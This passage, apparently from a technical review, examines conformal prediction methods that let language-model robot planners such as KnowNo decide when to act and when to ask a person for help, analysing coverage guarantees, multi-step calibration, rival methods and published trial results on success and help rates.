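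Vovk also gives a simpler formula for the margin, √(ln(1/δ) / 2N), which he calls "somewhat crude". For 400 scenarios it gives 7.6 percentage points, almost twice the exact margin. For 100 scenarios it gives 15.2 points, which would raise an 85 percent target above 100 percent. The exact calculation needs only a standard statistical function, so there is little reason to use the simpler formula.

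The 99 percent is the probability of drawing a good calibration set, not the robot's confidence in any one action. Even with a good set, the robot may choose wrongly in up to 15 percent of scenarios, and a developer cannot tell from the set itself whether it is good.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this stronger guarantee, which holds for a fixed calibration set, requires the scenarios to be i.i.d. The average guarantee requires only that they be exchangeable, which is a weaker assumption.

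The guarantee for a fixed set also depends on keeping the calibration cases separate from the data used to build the scores. Feldman and colleagues had as few as 25 examples of unsafe flight and didn't want to set any aside. They used *full* conformal prediction, which uses the same data for the scores and the threshold but treats the new case and the old ones alike, so the ranking argument still works. This preserves the average guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for some choices of score, there can be a substantial chance of drawing a data set with which full conformal prediction fails on every new case. Robots with language-model planners need this method less, because the model is already trained and all the labelled scenarios can be used for calibration.

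### Small sets on average

The claim that KnowNo keeps human help to a minimum rests on a theorem from Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*. They asked which rule for building sets has the smallest average size among all rules with a given coverage. If the true probability p(y | x) of every answer is known, the best rule is to include every answer whose probability reaches one fixed threshold:

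C(x) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ t }

Adding an option to a set always increases the set's size by one, and it increases coverage by the probability that the option is right. The way to reach the target coverage with the smallest total size is to add the most probable options first, whichever sets they belong to, and stop when coverage is high enough.

Suppose a robot meets only two kinds of scenario, equally often. In the easy kind, the two options have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and in the hard kind 0.6 and 0.4. The target coverage is 75 percent. A threshold of 0.6 includes one option in each kind, so coverage is (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 75 percent and the average set size is 1. A rule that required 75 percent coverage within each kind would include both options in the hard scenarios, raising the average size to 1.5. The fixed threshold has smaller sets because it allows more errors in the hard scenarios,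 where the robot acts without asking and is wrong 40 percent of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates warn of this pattern, so they don't consider the method with the smallest average set necessarily the best.

KnowNo's rule has the same form, but uses the planner's confidence in place of the true probability. Ren and colleagues state the condition that the two must match, and suggest that this may be roughly true of language models trained on large amounts of text. The biases towards certain letters and top drawers in their own results are reasons to doubt it. When the confidence is wrong, some other rule could reach the same coverage with smaller sets. *Introspective Planning* cites the theorem without the condition, and infers that robots using conformal prediction need the least human intervention.

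That inference has another gap, because the theorem is about the number of options, not the number of times the robot asks for help. Two robots could each carry out ten tasks with an average set size of 1.5 and still ask for help at different rates. A robot with five sets of one option and five sets of two asks five times, while a robot with eight sets of one option, one set of three and one set of four asks twice.

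When Ren and colleagues switched to a version of PaLM 2 trained to follow instructions, the average set in their kitchen scenarios shrank from 2.22 options to 1.86, but the robot still asked for help in 67 percent of scenarios. The new version had mostly trimmed sets of three or four options, so the questions were shorter but no less frequent. Shorter questions are still useful to the person answering them, but most people would expect the theorem's guarantee of "minimal help" to mean fewer questions.

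The two aims can conflict. Sadinle and colleagues note that the best rule sometimes produces an empty set, particularly when the required coverage is low. If the threshold is 0.4 and the options score 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, the set is empty. An empty set counts as zero in the average, so it is better than a set of one by the theorem's measure, but it leaves the robot with nothing to do and no options to offer. Sadinle and colleagues suggest either filling an empty set with the most probable answer or lowering the thresholds until no set is empty. Filling the set can't reduce coverage, but the robot would then act without asking even though no option reached the threshold. With KnowNo's five options, the set can't be empty if the threshold is 0.2 or lower, because five scores that add up to one always include one of at least 0.2.

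## Acting, asking and planning over several steps

Once the threshold is fixed, the robot acts without asking for help if its prediction set contains exactly one action. If the set contains several, the robot shows them to the person, who picks the right one or stops the robot if none is right. The robot also stops if the set is empty.

### From coverage to success

Conformal prediction guarantees only that the prediction set contains the correct action at the target rate. Ren and colleagues extend this to a guarantee about what the robot does by considering the possible cases. If the set contains the correct action, the robot takes it when it is the only option, and a person picks it when there are others. The robot fails only if the correct action is missing from the set, which happens in at most 15 percent of scenarios when the target is 85 percent. The argument assumes that people answer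 correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action.

When the correct action is missing from the prediction set, the robot may either act wrongly or ask for help. Suppose the person wants the plastic bowl in the microwave. If the set contains only the metal bowl, the robot microwaves it without asking, which may ruin the microwave. If the set contains the metal bowl and a sponge, the robot asks, the person sees that both options are wrong, and the robot stops, which delays the person by a minute. The guarantee limits only the combined probability of these two outcomes.

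This matters most for a robot that asks often. Suppose the target is 85 percent and the robot asks in 60 of every 100 scenarios and acts alone in 40. If all 15 failures allowed by the target occur in those 40, the robot fails in 37.5 percent of the scenarios where it acts alone. A robot that acted alone in 90 scenarios could fail in at most 17 percent of them. A user therefore can't judge from an 85 percent success rate how far to trust a robot when it acts without asking.

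### Putting the question into words

Reading a list of robot actions out to someone is awkward, so the robot can ask a question instead. In one of Ren and colleagues' trials, a robot arm sorts toy food onto a blue plate for things the person likes and a green plate for things they don't. If the prediction set contains both plates for the peanut butter, the robot can ask, "Do you like peanut butter or not?" Simple rules can produce such questions. For the kitchen robot and a two-armed robot, Ren and colleagues prompted the language model to write the question from the prediction set.

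The best question may be about the person's situation rather than the robot's actions. In the trial with two arms, a person asks for the mango and says they are next to the bin, but there is a bin on each side of the table. Each arm reaches only part of the table, so the robot has to choose which one to use. It can decide by asking where the person is standing, which is easier to answer than a question about arms.

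The guarantee covers the set of options but not the question that the language model writes from it. If the set has three options and the question mentions only two, the person may never hear the right one. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the person chooses directly from the set.

### Why a guarantee for one step is not enough

Many household tasks take several steps, and the planner chooses each step after learning the result of the previous one. In the sorting trial, three toy foods lie on the table. The prompt lists only some of the person's tastes, such as liking corn and pear and disliking pretzels and mustard, and the planner has to infer the rest.

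Suppose a developer sets a threshold that admits the correct action 95 percent of the time at each step. If the misses are independent, the chance that the threshold admits the correct action at every step is about 86 percent for a three-step task (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) and about 60 percent for a ten-step task.

After the first step, the planner's input also depends on what the robot has already done. If the robot has just put a donut on the wrong plate, the planner must continue from a situation that may not resemble any calibration scenario. The steps of one task are therefore not exchangeable with separate single steps, so even the 95 percent guarantee for each step may not hold.

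### One score for a whole task

KnowNo's remedy is to treat the whole task as one case. The calibration set consists of complete tasks, each with the correct action marked at every step, and each step assumes that the robot has done the earlier ones correctly. The confidence score of a task is the lowest score that any of its correct actions received:

f(x̄, ȳ) = min over t of f(xᵗ, yᵗ)

Here x̄ is the series of texts that the planner reads, ȳ is the series of correct actions, and t is the step number. The nonconformity score is one minus this value, and the software finds q̂ from the sorted scores as it does for single steps. Each task gives one score, however many steps it has, so a calibration set of 400 tasks gives 400 scores.

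A robot in the middle of a task can't compute the lowest score, because it hasn't reached the later steps. It doesn't need to. At each step it applies the same threshold to the options it has:

Cᵗ = { y : f(xᵗ, y) ≥ 1 − q̂ }

This works because the smallest of several numbers reaches a threshold exactly when all of them do:

min over t of f(xᵗ, yᵗ) ≥ 1 − q̂ ⟺ f(xᵗ, yᵗ) ≥ 1 − q̂ for every t ⟺ yᵗ is in Cᵗ for every t

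Calibration ensures that the correct series of actions reaches the threshold at the target rate. A series reaches the threshold exactly when the prediction set at every step contains that step's action, so the sets include the correct action at every step of the series at the target rate.

Suppose the correct actions in a three-step task score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7. The task's score is the lowest of the three, 0.4, so its nonconformity score is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.35, all three correct actions enter their prediction sets. The other options' scores total 0.1 at the first step and 0.3 at the third, so none reaches the threshold and the robot acts without asking for help. At the second step, a wrong option with a score of 0.5 would also enter the set, and the robot would ask. If the threshold were 0.45, that wrong option would be the only one in the set. The robot would take it without asking,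 and the task would fail because of that one step.

The argument still holds for a real robot that makes mistakes, even though the calibration tasks contain none. The first step is the same in both cases. If the prediction set for that step contains the correct action, the robot takes it, either on its own or after asking for help, so the second step is also the same as in a task without mistakes. The same reasoning applies to each later step. The robot can therefore reach a situation that calibration doesn't cover only after a prediction set has left out the correct action, and by then the task already counts as a failure.

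The guarantee holds on average across tasks of all lengths in the calibration set. A long task has more steps at which the score could be low, so ten-step tasks may well fail more often than two-step tasks.

Ren and colleagues also extend their claim about minimal help to several steps, again assuming that the scores match the true probabilities. That assumption can hardly hold for whole tasks, because KnowNo scores a series of actions by its lowest step score, while the probability that the whole series is right is the product of the probabilities at each step. Even with perfect scores at each step, a series that scores 0.5 and 0.5 is right with probability 0.25, and one that scores 0.4 and 0.9 with probability 0.36, yet KnowNo ranks the first series higher. Using the product would correct the ranking, but the robot could not apply it step by step, because whether an action passed would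 depend on the scores of later steps.

### Splitting the errors between the steps

An older way to cover several steps is to divide the allowed error among them. With a target of 85 percent and three steps, each step may miss the correct action 5 percent of the time. The chance that at least one step misses is at most the sum of the three chances, or 15 percent. This limit, called the union bound, holds however the misses depend on each other.

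Ren and colleagues reject this method as too conservative, but how conservative it is depends on whether the misses tend to fall in the same tasks. If the misses are independent, three steps at 95 percent give 85.7 percent success, and ten steps at 98.5 percent give 86.0 percent, both barely above the user's target of 85 percent. But a planner that has misjudged someone's tastes may misplace several foods in one task. In the extreme case, all the misses in the three-step example fall in the same 5 percent of tasks, so the robot succeeds 95 percent of the time and asks more questions than the target required. Calibration on whole tasks avoids this, because a task with three low scores still counts as one failure.

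Splitting the allowed error across steps also requires more data. In a ten-step task, each step can be allowed to miss only 1.5 percent of the time, and a developer needs at least 66 calibration tasks before the robot can act alone at all. Calibrating on whole tasks requires at least six, though a threshold based on so few would be very unreliable.

On the other hand, splitting allows a separate threshold for each step. If the second step is always the hard one, its low scores determine KnowNo's single threshold. That threshold may then let wrong options into the sets at the easy steps and make the robot ask needless questions.

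### When more than one action is right

When either a Coke or a Pepsi will do, calibration uses whichever scores higher. This rule is the same in every scenario, so the scenarios remain independent draws from one distribution and the usual proof applies. The prediction set contains the highest-scoring acceptable action at the target rate. If it also contains the other acceptable action, the robot asks an unnecessary question.

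In a single-step task, the person can pick any acceptable action from the set, but the choice is less free over several steps. If the task is to pick up three blocks in any order, six sequences are correct. Calibration follows only one of them, taking the acceptable action with the highest score at each step. If the person picks the green block when the blue one scored higher, the robot moves onto a sequence that wasn't used in calibration, and the correct actions there may score below the threshold.

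Ren and colleagues therefore list the options by score and ask the person to choose the highest-scoring acceptable one. The robot needs no such instruction to stay on the path when it acts alone. Any set that contains an acceptable action also contains the highest-scoring acceptable one, so if the set's only action is acceptable, it must be that one.

This is an odd thing to ask of a person, who may have a reason to want the green block first. A spoken question also tends not to convey the ranking. With blocks, the order probably barely affects how hard the remaining steps are, but it could matter more in a kitchen, where putting one thing away may block access to another.

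### Teams of robots

Yiannis Kantaros's group at Washington University in St. Louis, which also developed CoFineLLM, has extended the method to teams. If a team is treated as one robot that performs several actions at once, the number of options grows exponentially with team size. With 28 possible actions per robot, a team of 15 has about 5 × 10²¹ joint actions to score at every step.

Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, present the S-ATLAS planner, in which robots choose actions in turn. Each robot's prompt includes what the others have already chosen, and its prediction set covers only its own actions, so the person can see which robot needs help. A mission with three robots and ten time steps becomes a series of 30 choices, and calibration uses the lowest score in the series, as in KnowNo. The method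 guarantees that the team's whole plan is correct at the target rate. The mission then succeeds if the robots carry out every action without error and people answer correctly.

In simulated household missions with GPT-3.5 as the planner, the plans were correct 94.6 percent of the time, against a target of 90 percent. The robots asked for help with 4.4 percent of their choices. At that rate, a mission with 30 choices would involve more than one question on average.

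S-ATLAS can also try to avoid asking for help by changing the order in which the robots choose. In one mission, a team had to fetch a bottle of water from a closed fridge. The first robot's set contained both going to the bottle and going to the fridge. When a different robot chose first, its set contained only the sensible action, going to the fridge. Changing the order solved the problem in two of five missions with sets of several options.

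Wang and colleagues argue that reordering preserves the guarantee as long as the order also varies in the calibration tasks. They seem to overlook how the robots pick an order. Suppose one order in ten gives a set with a single wrong action, and the other nine give sets with the right action and one other. With a random order, the set would include the right action nine times out of ten. But a team that keeps trying new orders until the set contains only one action will end up with the wrong one. The main trials allowed no reordering, so the 94.6 percent result doesn't test this part of the method.

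*CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, 2026) uses conformal prediction to decide what robots should tell each other. Two robots explore a house to answer questions such as whether the washing machine is on. When one robot sees an object, a language model judges whether the other robot is looking for that object or for something likely to be near it. The first robot reports the object only if the model's confidence reaches a threshold. Any guarantee covers only these judgements of relevance, not whether the robots answer the questions correctly. The method also doesn't decide when to ask a person.

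Even the narrower guarantee is doubtful, because Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds at the 60th and 82nd percentiles of the confidence scores in the calibration set and keep only what lies above. Taken literally, that would admit only about 40 and 18 percent of the correct judgements, which is strict filtering rather than high coverage. The filtering does seem to help. Robots that used it answered all their questions in 445 seconds on average, against 594 seconds for robots that explored without communicating. Robots that shared unfiltered messages did about as well as one of the teams that didn't communicate.

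### Missions in a formal language

Kantaros's group has also combined conformal prediction with linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators for "eventually", "always" and "until". Existing software can work out a valid order of steps from an LTL formula. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) lets the user write a formula whose parts are sub-tasks in ordinary words. For example, the formula could require a robot to deliver a pen, but only after it has delivered an apple or a drink. Conventional planning software picks the next sub-task, and the language model chooses the actions for it.

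When a prediction set contains several actions, the HERACLEs system first looks for another sub-task that would also advance the mission, and asks a person only if there is none. Its guarantee covers the entire mission, but assumes that the planning software always finds a valid order when one exists, that the robot's skills never fail, and that people answer correctly. Switching sub-tasks until a set contains only one action raises the same concern as reordering a team, though success stayed above the target in the trials. With Llama 2-13b as the planner and a target of 90 percent, HERACLEs completed 93.3 percent of missions. Its help rate was 9 percent, compared with 81 percent for KnowNo.

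Much of that difference arises because the user does more of the planning beforehand for HERACLEs, by writing a formula that divides the mission into simple parts. KnowNo received the same mission as one long instruction. Wang and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a mission to deliver four objects. The help rate was 10 percent when the formula listed four separate deliveries, 35 percent when it merged two of them into one sub-task, 50 percent with three merged, and 85 percent with all four merged.

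Most people can't write such formulas, so a natural next step is to translate them from ordinary instructions. "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" becomes

◇(p_red_box ∧ ◇(storage ∧ pd))

where ◇ means "eventually", ∧ means "and", and the three names stand for picking up the box, being in storage and putting the box down. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, build the formula piece by piece, with a prediction set for each piece. They score the candidates by counting repeated answers, so the method also works with closed models. If a set has several entries, a second language model produces its own set, and the software keeps only the candidates that appear in both. A person has to choose only if several remain.

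The method guarantees that the finished formula means the same as the instruction at the rate the user chose, but not that a robot will carry it out. In one comparison, adding the second model cut the share of formulas that needed a person's help from 36.5 to 4 percent. The drawback is that the right piece is kept only if both models include it.

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) decides whether to accept or withhold a finished formula from any translator. One language model translates the formula back into ordinary words, and another compares the result with the original instruction. The formula's score depends on this comparison and on how well repeated translations agree with each other. The system then uses conformal risk control to limit how often it accepts a wrong formula, which corresponds to the more dangerous failure in the microwave example.

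The calculation is simple. Among n calibration translations, the system picks the most permissive threshold for which

(wrong formulas accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the error rate that the user allows. With 200 translations and a limit of 10 percent, the threshold may let through at most 19 wrong formulas. On the hardest instructions for SpaTiaL, a language that includes spatial relations, this cut the share of wrong formulas reaching the robot from 30.9 to 8.8 percent, while the system withheld about 23 percent of all formulas. Those 8.8 percent are a share of all instructions. Among the formulas that the system accepted, about 11 percent were wrong.

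Wang and colleagues also used the same scores to set a threshold for coverage. When GPT-5.2 translated instructions into another formal language, the system with that threshold accepted too many wrong formulas in 13 of 18 settings, so a coverage guarantee is a poor substitute for a limit on unnoticed errors. But risk control doesn't guarantee a useful system, because a system can meet the limit by withholding everything. When GPT-5.2 translated instructions into LTL, at least half of its formulas were wrong, and with a limit of 10 percent the system accepted none.

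## What the first robot trials measured

In 2023 Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in a tabletop simulation and with a single robot arm, a pair of arms and a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The planner was the large version of PaLM 2, except in a few extra runs of the kitchen scenarios. The experiments assumed that people answer the robot's questions truthfully, so each success rate measures the robot and its helper together. *Plan success* means the robot chose the right action, with or without help, and *task success* means it also carried the action out.

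### Blocks, bowls and vague words

The tasks on the simulated table took one step each, and the instructions were vague about an attribute, a number or a position. Ren and colleagues ran 200 trials for each method and each kind of ambiguity, with a target success rate of 85 percent.

A planner with a good vocabulary can resolve most attribute ambiguities, such as "navy" for blue or "cuboid" for a block, though "the blue object" could be either a block or a bowl. Vocabulary doesn't help with the other two kinds of ambiguity, numeric and spatial. "A handful" could mean two or three, "near" could mean any of four sides, and "lateral to" could mean left or right.

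Even an ideal planner would therefore have to ask often. If two and three are equally likely, a robot that acts without asking is wrong half the time. To succeed in 85 of 100 scenarios, it can act alone in at most 30 and must ask in at least 70. KnowNo asked in 79 percent of the numeric scenarios, so most of its questions there were unavoidable.

Across the three kinds of ambiguity, KnowNo came closer to the 85 percent target than any of the five other methods. Those methods landed further from the target as the instructions became more ambiguous.

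### Five rival methods

**Simple Set** uses the same letter probabilities as KnowNo but adds options to a set, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passes the target. If the target is 85 percent and the top two options score 0.80 and 0.10, both enter the set and the robot asks for help, even if the second option is implausible. If a wrong option scores 0.90, the robot carries it out without asking. The method assumes the planner's probabilities are accurate, so it has no protection against an overconfident planner.

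Ren and colleagues give examples from the kitchen in which KnowNo acted correctly and Simple Set asked for help. In one, the counter holds three bags of chips and the person says "Bring me a bag of chips," so any bag will do. KnowNo's set contained only one option, the multigrain chips. Simple Set's also contained putting the jalapeño chips in the recycling bin, so the robot would have asked the person to choose between the two.

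**Ensemble Set** adds up the answer frequencies from 20 repeated queries instead of the letter probabilities, which takes 20 times the computation. Like Simple Set, it did not reach the target consistently. Ren and colleagues suggest calibrating the frequencies with conformal prediction. This would address the missed target but would not recover right answers that the planner never gives.

**Prompt Set** leaves the whole decision to the language model. The prompt shows a few scenarios with the options that could be correct in each, and the model writes its own list, such as "A, C". Prompt Set performed worst among the methods that ask for help, with 35 percent success on the spatial instructions.

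Some of that failure was due to the model. When *Introspective Planning* repeated the comparison on kitchen tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, Prompt Set reached 90 percent success and asked for help in 65.5 percent of scenarios, while KnowNo reached 83 percent and asked in 72 percent. But on a test of only safety-critical scenarios, KnowNo's success stayed at 83 percent while Prompt Set's fell to 55 percent, and Prompt Set has no setting that a user can adjust in response.

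The **Binary** method has the model write its most likely action and then label it "Certain" or "Uncertain". It worked well at some success levels in the simulation, but the user can't choose the level, and when the label is "Uncertain", the robot has no list of options to offer the person.

How often the label appears also varies a great deal between tasks. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested Binary with GPT-3.5-Turbo on KnowNo's 300 kitchen tasks, where it asked for help 99 percent of the time. On AmbiK's own kitchen tasks, which have longer plans and more objects, it almost never asked. KnowNo didn't ask on those tasks either, and Binary's answers contained far more of the keywords expected in a correct action (69 percent against KnowNo's 28 percent for clear instructions). A share of keywords is not a success rate, so these figures can't be compared with a target success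 rate. They show that Binary can pick good actions even when its label doesn't reliably indicate when to ask.

**No Help** always carries out the top-scoring option, as SayCan did. It shows how good the planner is on its own.

Prompt Set, Binary and No Help never receive the 85 percent target, so their distance from it is a poor measure of their quality. One of them might have matched a different target. Their weakness is that a user cannot request a particular success rate. Ren and colleagues thought fine-tuning (further training on examples) might strengthen Prompt Set and Binary, and tried it on GPT-3. The model answered the multiple-choice questions very poorly, and even with thousands of examples it memorised them without learning the task.

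### Sorting food with a robot arm

In the real robot trials, Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo mainly with Simple Set. The first trial used a UR5 robot arm and 28 toy foods, half of which an imagined person liked. In each task, the arm had to sort three foods, always a mix of liked and disliked, onto two plates.

The prompt included the person's opinion of only ten foods. The person mostly preferred healthy food, but peach was among the listed dislikes, so a planner that relied on healthiness alone would make mistakes.

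KnowNo's target was 75 percent, and each method had 50 trials. To make the comparison fair, Ren and colleagues first used simulation to find the Simple Set target that gave the same rate of planning errors as KnowNo. That target was 58 percent. They did the same for the kitchen, where a Simple Set target of 76 percent matched KnowNo's target of 85 percent.

| Trial | Method | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Help rate |
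|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps, 92% of tasks |
| Food sorting | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps, 100% of tasks |
| Food sorting | No Help | 41% | 38% | – | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| Kitchen | No Help | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |

KnowNo met its target in food sorting, but it finished only four of the 50 tasks without asking for help. Each task had three steps, and KnowNo asked for help on 58 percent of steps, or about 1.7 times per task. That is a lot of questions for sorting three pieces of food, which a person could do in the time it takes to answer them.

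The search for matching targets also shows that Simple Set doesn't reliably deliver the percentage a user enters. A user who entered 58 percent would get 76 percent, and one who entered 76 percent in the kitchen would get 87 percent. To find the right number, users would have to try the method on scenarios with known answers, which is a form of calibration.

### The office kitchen

In the kitchen, a mobile robot picked up an object from the counter, put one away or threw one out. Plan success was 87 percent, against a target of 85 percent. Task success was lower, at 76 percent, mostly because some movements failed.

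The robot asked for help in 67 percent of scenarios, although the instructions seem to require far fewer questions. A good planner could handle five of the seven equally common types of instruction alone. Two of the five have one right answer ("Bring me a Coke"), two have several ("Bring me a cola"), and one requires working out what a pronoun refers to. For example, the counter holds an apple and a bottle of water, and the person says that "it is rotten" and asks the robot to dispose of it.

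The remaining two types are spatially ambiguous requests and requests with an unsafe reading. A planner that got the first five types right and guessed correctly on half of the other two would be right in about 86 percent of scenarios (6/7) without asking anything. PaLM 2 was right in 62 percent. Most of the questions in the kitchen therefore probably came from the planner's weaknesses rather than from how people worded their requests.

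The trial gave the robot no way to refuse an unsafe request outright. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) notes that KnowNo and its direct successors choose only between acting and asking, and proposes a system that can also refuse, with a separate penalty for refusing. When told to put a metal bowl in the microwave, a robot using KnowNo could avoid doing so only if it asked for help and the person stopped it, or if no option reached the threshold.

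### Two arms

The fourth set-up used two Kuka arms, and the planner often had to choose between them without enough information. Ren and colleagues made these scenarios ambiguous on purpose and expected the robot to ask for help often. Plans succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios against a target of 85 percent, a shortfall small enough to be chance, and the robot asked for help in 92 percent. In ten trials with the real arms, it succeeded nine times and asked for help nine times.

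Some of those questions were unnecessary. One of the eight instruction types named the arm to use, as in "Pick up the mango with the left arm". If the types were equally common, these instructions made up 12.5 percent of the scenarios, and the robot must have asked about some of them, because it acted without asking in only 8 percent.

### How much asking KnowNo saved

Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10 to 24 percent less human help than rival methods. The size of the reduction depends heavily on what is compared.

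KnowNo's largest reduction was on the simulated table, where it asked for help up to 24 percent less than Simple Set, but only at certain success levels. The gap was widest for the most ambiguous instructions. In food sorting, the help rate fell by 14 percentage points when counted by steps (from 72 to 58). Counted by tasks, it fell by only 8 points (from 100 to 92), which is below the claimed range. In the kitchen, it fell by 14 points.

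These savings also depend on tuning Simple Set to the same success rate. With its target left at 75 percent in food sorting, Simple Set asked for help at 87 percent of steps, 29 percentage points more than KnowNo. But it would presumably also have succeeded more often, so that difference exaggerates KnowNo's advantage.

Compared with other methods, KnowNo may not reduce the amount of help needed. Ensemble Set combined high success with little help at the lower targets, and Binary compared well at some success levels. But KnowNo needs one letter query to Ensemble Set's 20 and lets the user choose the success rate, which Binary does not.

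KnowNo differs from No Help only in asking questions, so a useful measure is the number of questions per additional correct plan. In the kitchen, 67 questions per 100 tasks raised the number of correct plans from 62 to 87, or about 2.7 questions for each additional success. In food sorting, about 174 questions per 100 tasks raised it from 41 to 76, or about five questions for each. Five questions are a lot to keep a toy donut off the wrong plate but few to avoid a fire, so whether asking is worthwhile depends on how serious the mistake would be.

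### What changes with the model

The run with GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) used the kitchen scenarios without the robot. Plan success was 87 percent, the same as with PaLM 2, but the help rate was 86 percent instead of 67, and the average prediction set had 2.50 options instead of 2.22.

Calibration lowered the threshold to compensate for GPT-3.5's poorer scores. The guarantee sets the success rate, and the quality of the model largely determines how many questions the robot must ask to reach it.

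Ivanova and colleagues later reran KnowNo's kitchen tasks with GPT-3.5-Turbo. They measured 79 percent success and reported the help rate as 80 percent in one place and 85 percent in another. They attribute the lower success rate to the change of model. A simpler explanation is that they set the target at 80 percent instead of 85, since a calibrated robot's success rate should follow the target whichever model it uses.

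*Introspective Planning* compares models more directly by running KnowNo with both text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 Turbo at a target success rate of 85 percent. On kitchen tasks with added safety hazards, both models succeeded 84.5 percent of the time, but the help rate fell from 94 percent with text-davinci-003 to 77.5 percent with GPT-4 Turbo. On ordinary kitchen tasks, both succeeded 83 percent of the time, and the help rate fell only slightly, from 74.5 to 72 percent.

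Two further tests measured clear and ambiguous instructions separately. On 200 clear instructions, switching to GPT-4 Turbo cut the help rate from 67 to 36.5 percent. On 200 ambiguous ones, the rate fell only from 86.5 to 85.5 percent. The better model removed many of the needless questions and almost none of the warranted ones, but the robot still asked for help on more than a third of the clear instructions.

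Both models are old, and a current one might well do better. However, Derner notes that current proprietary models often do not expose the token probabilities that KnowNo needs.

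## Introspective planning and fine-tuning: fewer needless questions

A developer who wants a robot to ask fewer questions and still meet its target success rate has to improve the planner's scores, so that the right action gets most of the confidence. Kaiqu Liang, Zixu Zhang and Jaime Fernández Fisac of Princeton University do this in *Introspective Planning* by giving the planner worked examples and having it reason before it scores the options. Wang and colleagues fine-tune the planner instead in CoFineLLM. Both methods then calibrate a threshold as KnowNo does.

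### Reasons written with the answer in hand

For introspective planning, the developer first prepares a store of worked examples. For each training task, the language model takes the scene and the instruction as input and generates some options. A person marks every valid option, and the model then generates an explanation of why those options are right. For example, if the instruction is "Put that drink in the top drawer" and the counter holds an orange soda and a Pepsi, the person marks both drinks as valid, and the model's explanation is that the instruction doesn't specify which one. The software stores each example under an *embedding* of its instruction, a list of numbers that represents the instruction's meaning.

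In introspective planning, the model is given the right answers before it writes its explanation. Two older methods, Auto-CoT and Retrieval-Q-CoT, also store examples of reasoning, but the model writes them without the answers, so some of them support the wrong action. On ordinary kitchen tasks with GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), and without conformal prediction, Auto-CoT succeeded 71.5 percent of the time, Retrieval-Q-CoT 73 percent, and introspective planning 92 percent. The gap nearly closed with GPT-4 Turbo, where the rates were 97, 96.5 and 99.5 percent, presumably because a better model makes fewer mistakes in the reasoning it stores.

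When a new request arrives, the software finds the three stored instructions with the most similar embeddings and adds those examples to the prompt. In one published case, a person asks the robot to dry an iPad in the microwave. The software retrieves examples about drying a shirt in the microwave, warming food on a plate, and placing a bowl in the microwave when the counter holds one metal and one plastic bowl. The planner then lists options for the iPad, explains that the request is unsafe, and chooses "an option not listed here", as its prompt instructs for unsafe requests.

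To apply conformal prediction, the software then scores each option by its letter, as in KnowNo, but with the planner's explanation in the prompt. The calibration scenarios go through the same steps, so their scores also reflect the planner's reasoning.

The search for examples uses only the instruction. A request for "the soda" therefore retrieves the same three examples whether the counter holds one soda or three, and the planner has to distinguish these cases itself. The method also depends on the person marking accurately, because the model will write a plausible reason for whatever they mark. The plate example in the iPad case allows a plastic plate as well as a ceramic one, which may be wrong for some plastics.

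Liang and colleagues found that a store of 100 examples was enough for ordinary kitchen tasks and 200 for tasks with more hazards. Running introspective planning on the kitchen tasks with GPT-4 cost $9.80, compared with $4.80 for KnowNo, mostly because the prompts and answers were longer.

### Why better scores mean fewer questions

The threshold, 1 − q̂, depends on how the correct action scored in the calibration scenarios. If reasoning raises those scores, the nonconformity scores fall, which lowers q̂ and raises the threshold, so fewer wrong options reach it.

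In the earlier example with 19 calibration scenarios, the 18th smallest nonconformity score was 0.82, so the threshold was 0.18. Two options, with confidence 0.55 and 0.25, reached it, so the robot asked. If better reasoning reduced the 18th score to 0.70, the threshold would be 0.30 and only the first option would reach it. The robot would then act without asking, at the same target success rate. In practice, reasoning should also lower the wrong option's confidence in the new scene, making the robot even less likely to ask. Liang and colleagues found that introspective planning had a higher threshold than KnowNo.

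Some ambiguous requests need a larger set. In one scene, the person asked for "the sponge" when there was a clean one and a dirty one. KnowNo's set contained only the clean sponge, so the robot would have brought it without asking. With introspective planning, the set contained both. In another scene, the person asked for "the bowl" to be put on the stove when there was a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. KnowNo's set contained both bowls and "an option not listed here", while introspective planning reduced it to the metal bowl.

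Real ambiguity also limits how high the threshold can go. In an example from Liang and colleagues, someone asks the robot to bake cookies, and a metal tray and a glass tray are both suitable. The planner gives the metal tray 0.58 and the glass tray 0.32, so if the person wanted the glass tray, the correct action scores only 0.32. More reasoning can't reveal that preference. Two options can't both score above 0.5, so in at least half of such scenarios the wanted option scores 0.5 or less. If more than 30 percent of a large calibration set is like this, a target of 85 percent keeps the threshold at 0.5 or below. This does little harm if the planner scores plainly wrong options well below the threshold.

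### Telling needless questions from useful ones

The help rate includes both necessary questions, such as which of two drawers to use, and needless ones, such as a question about the only Coke on the counter. Liang and colleagues therefore add measures that separate the two.

The *exact set rate* is the share of scenarios in which the prediction set contains all the valid options and nothing else. The *over-ask rate* is the share of clear scenarios in which the robot asks anyway. The *overstep rate* measures how often the robot acts alone when it should have asked, or when its choice is wrong. The published figures suggest this rate is a share of the scenarios in which the robot acts alone, not of all scenarios. The *unsafe contamination rate* is the share of prediction sets that contain a potentially unsafe option.

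In the example of the two bowls and the microwave, only the plastic bowl is valid, so a set with just that bowl is exact. A set with both bowls counts as a success because it contains the right action, but it also counts as over-asking and as unsafe contamination. A set with only the metal bowl counts as overstepping.

### The safety test

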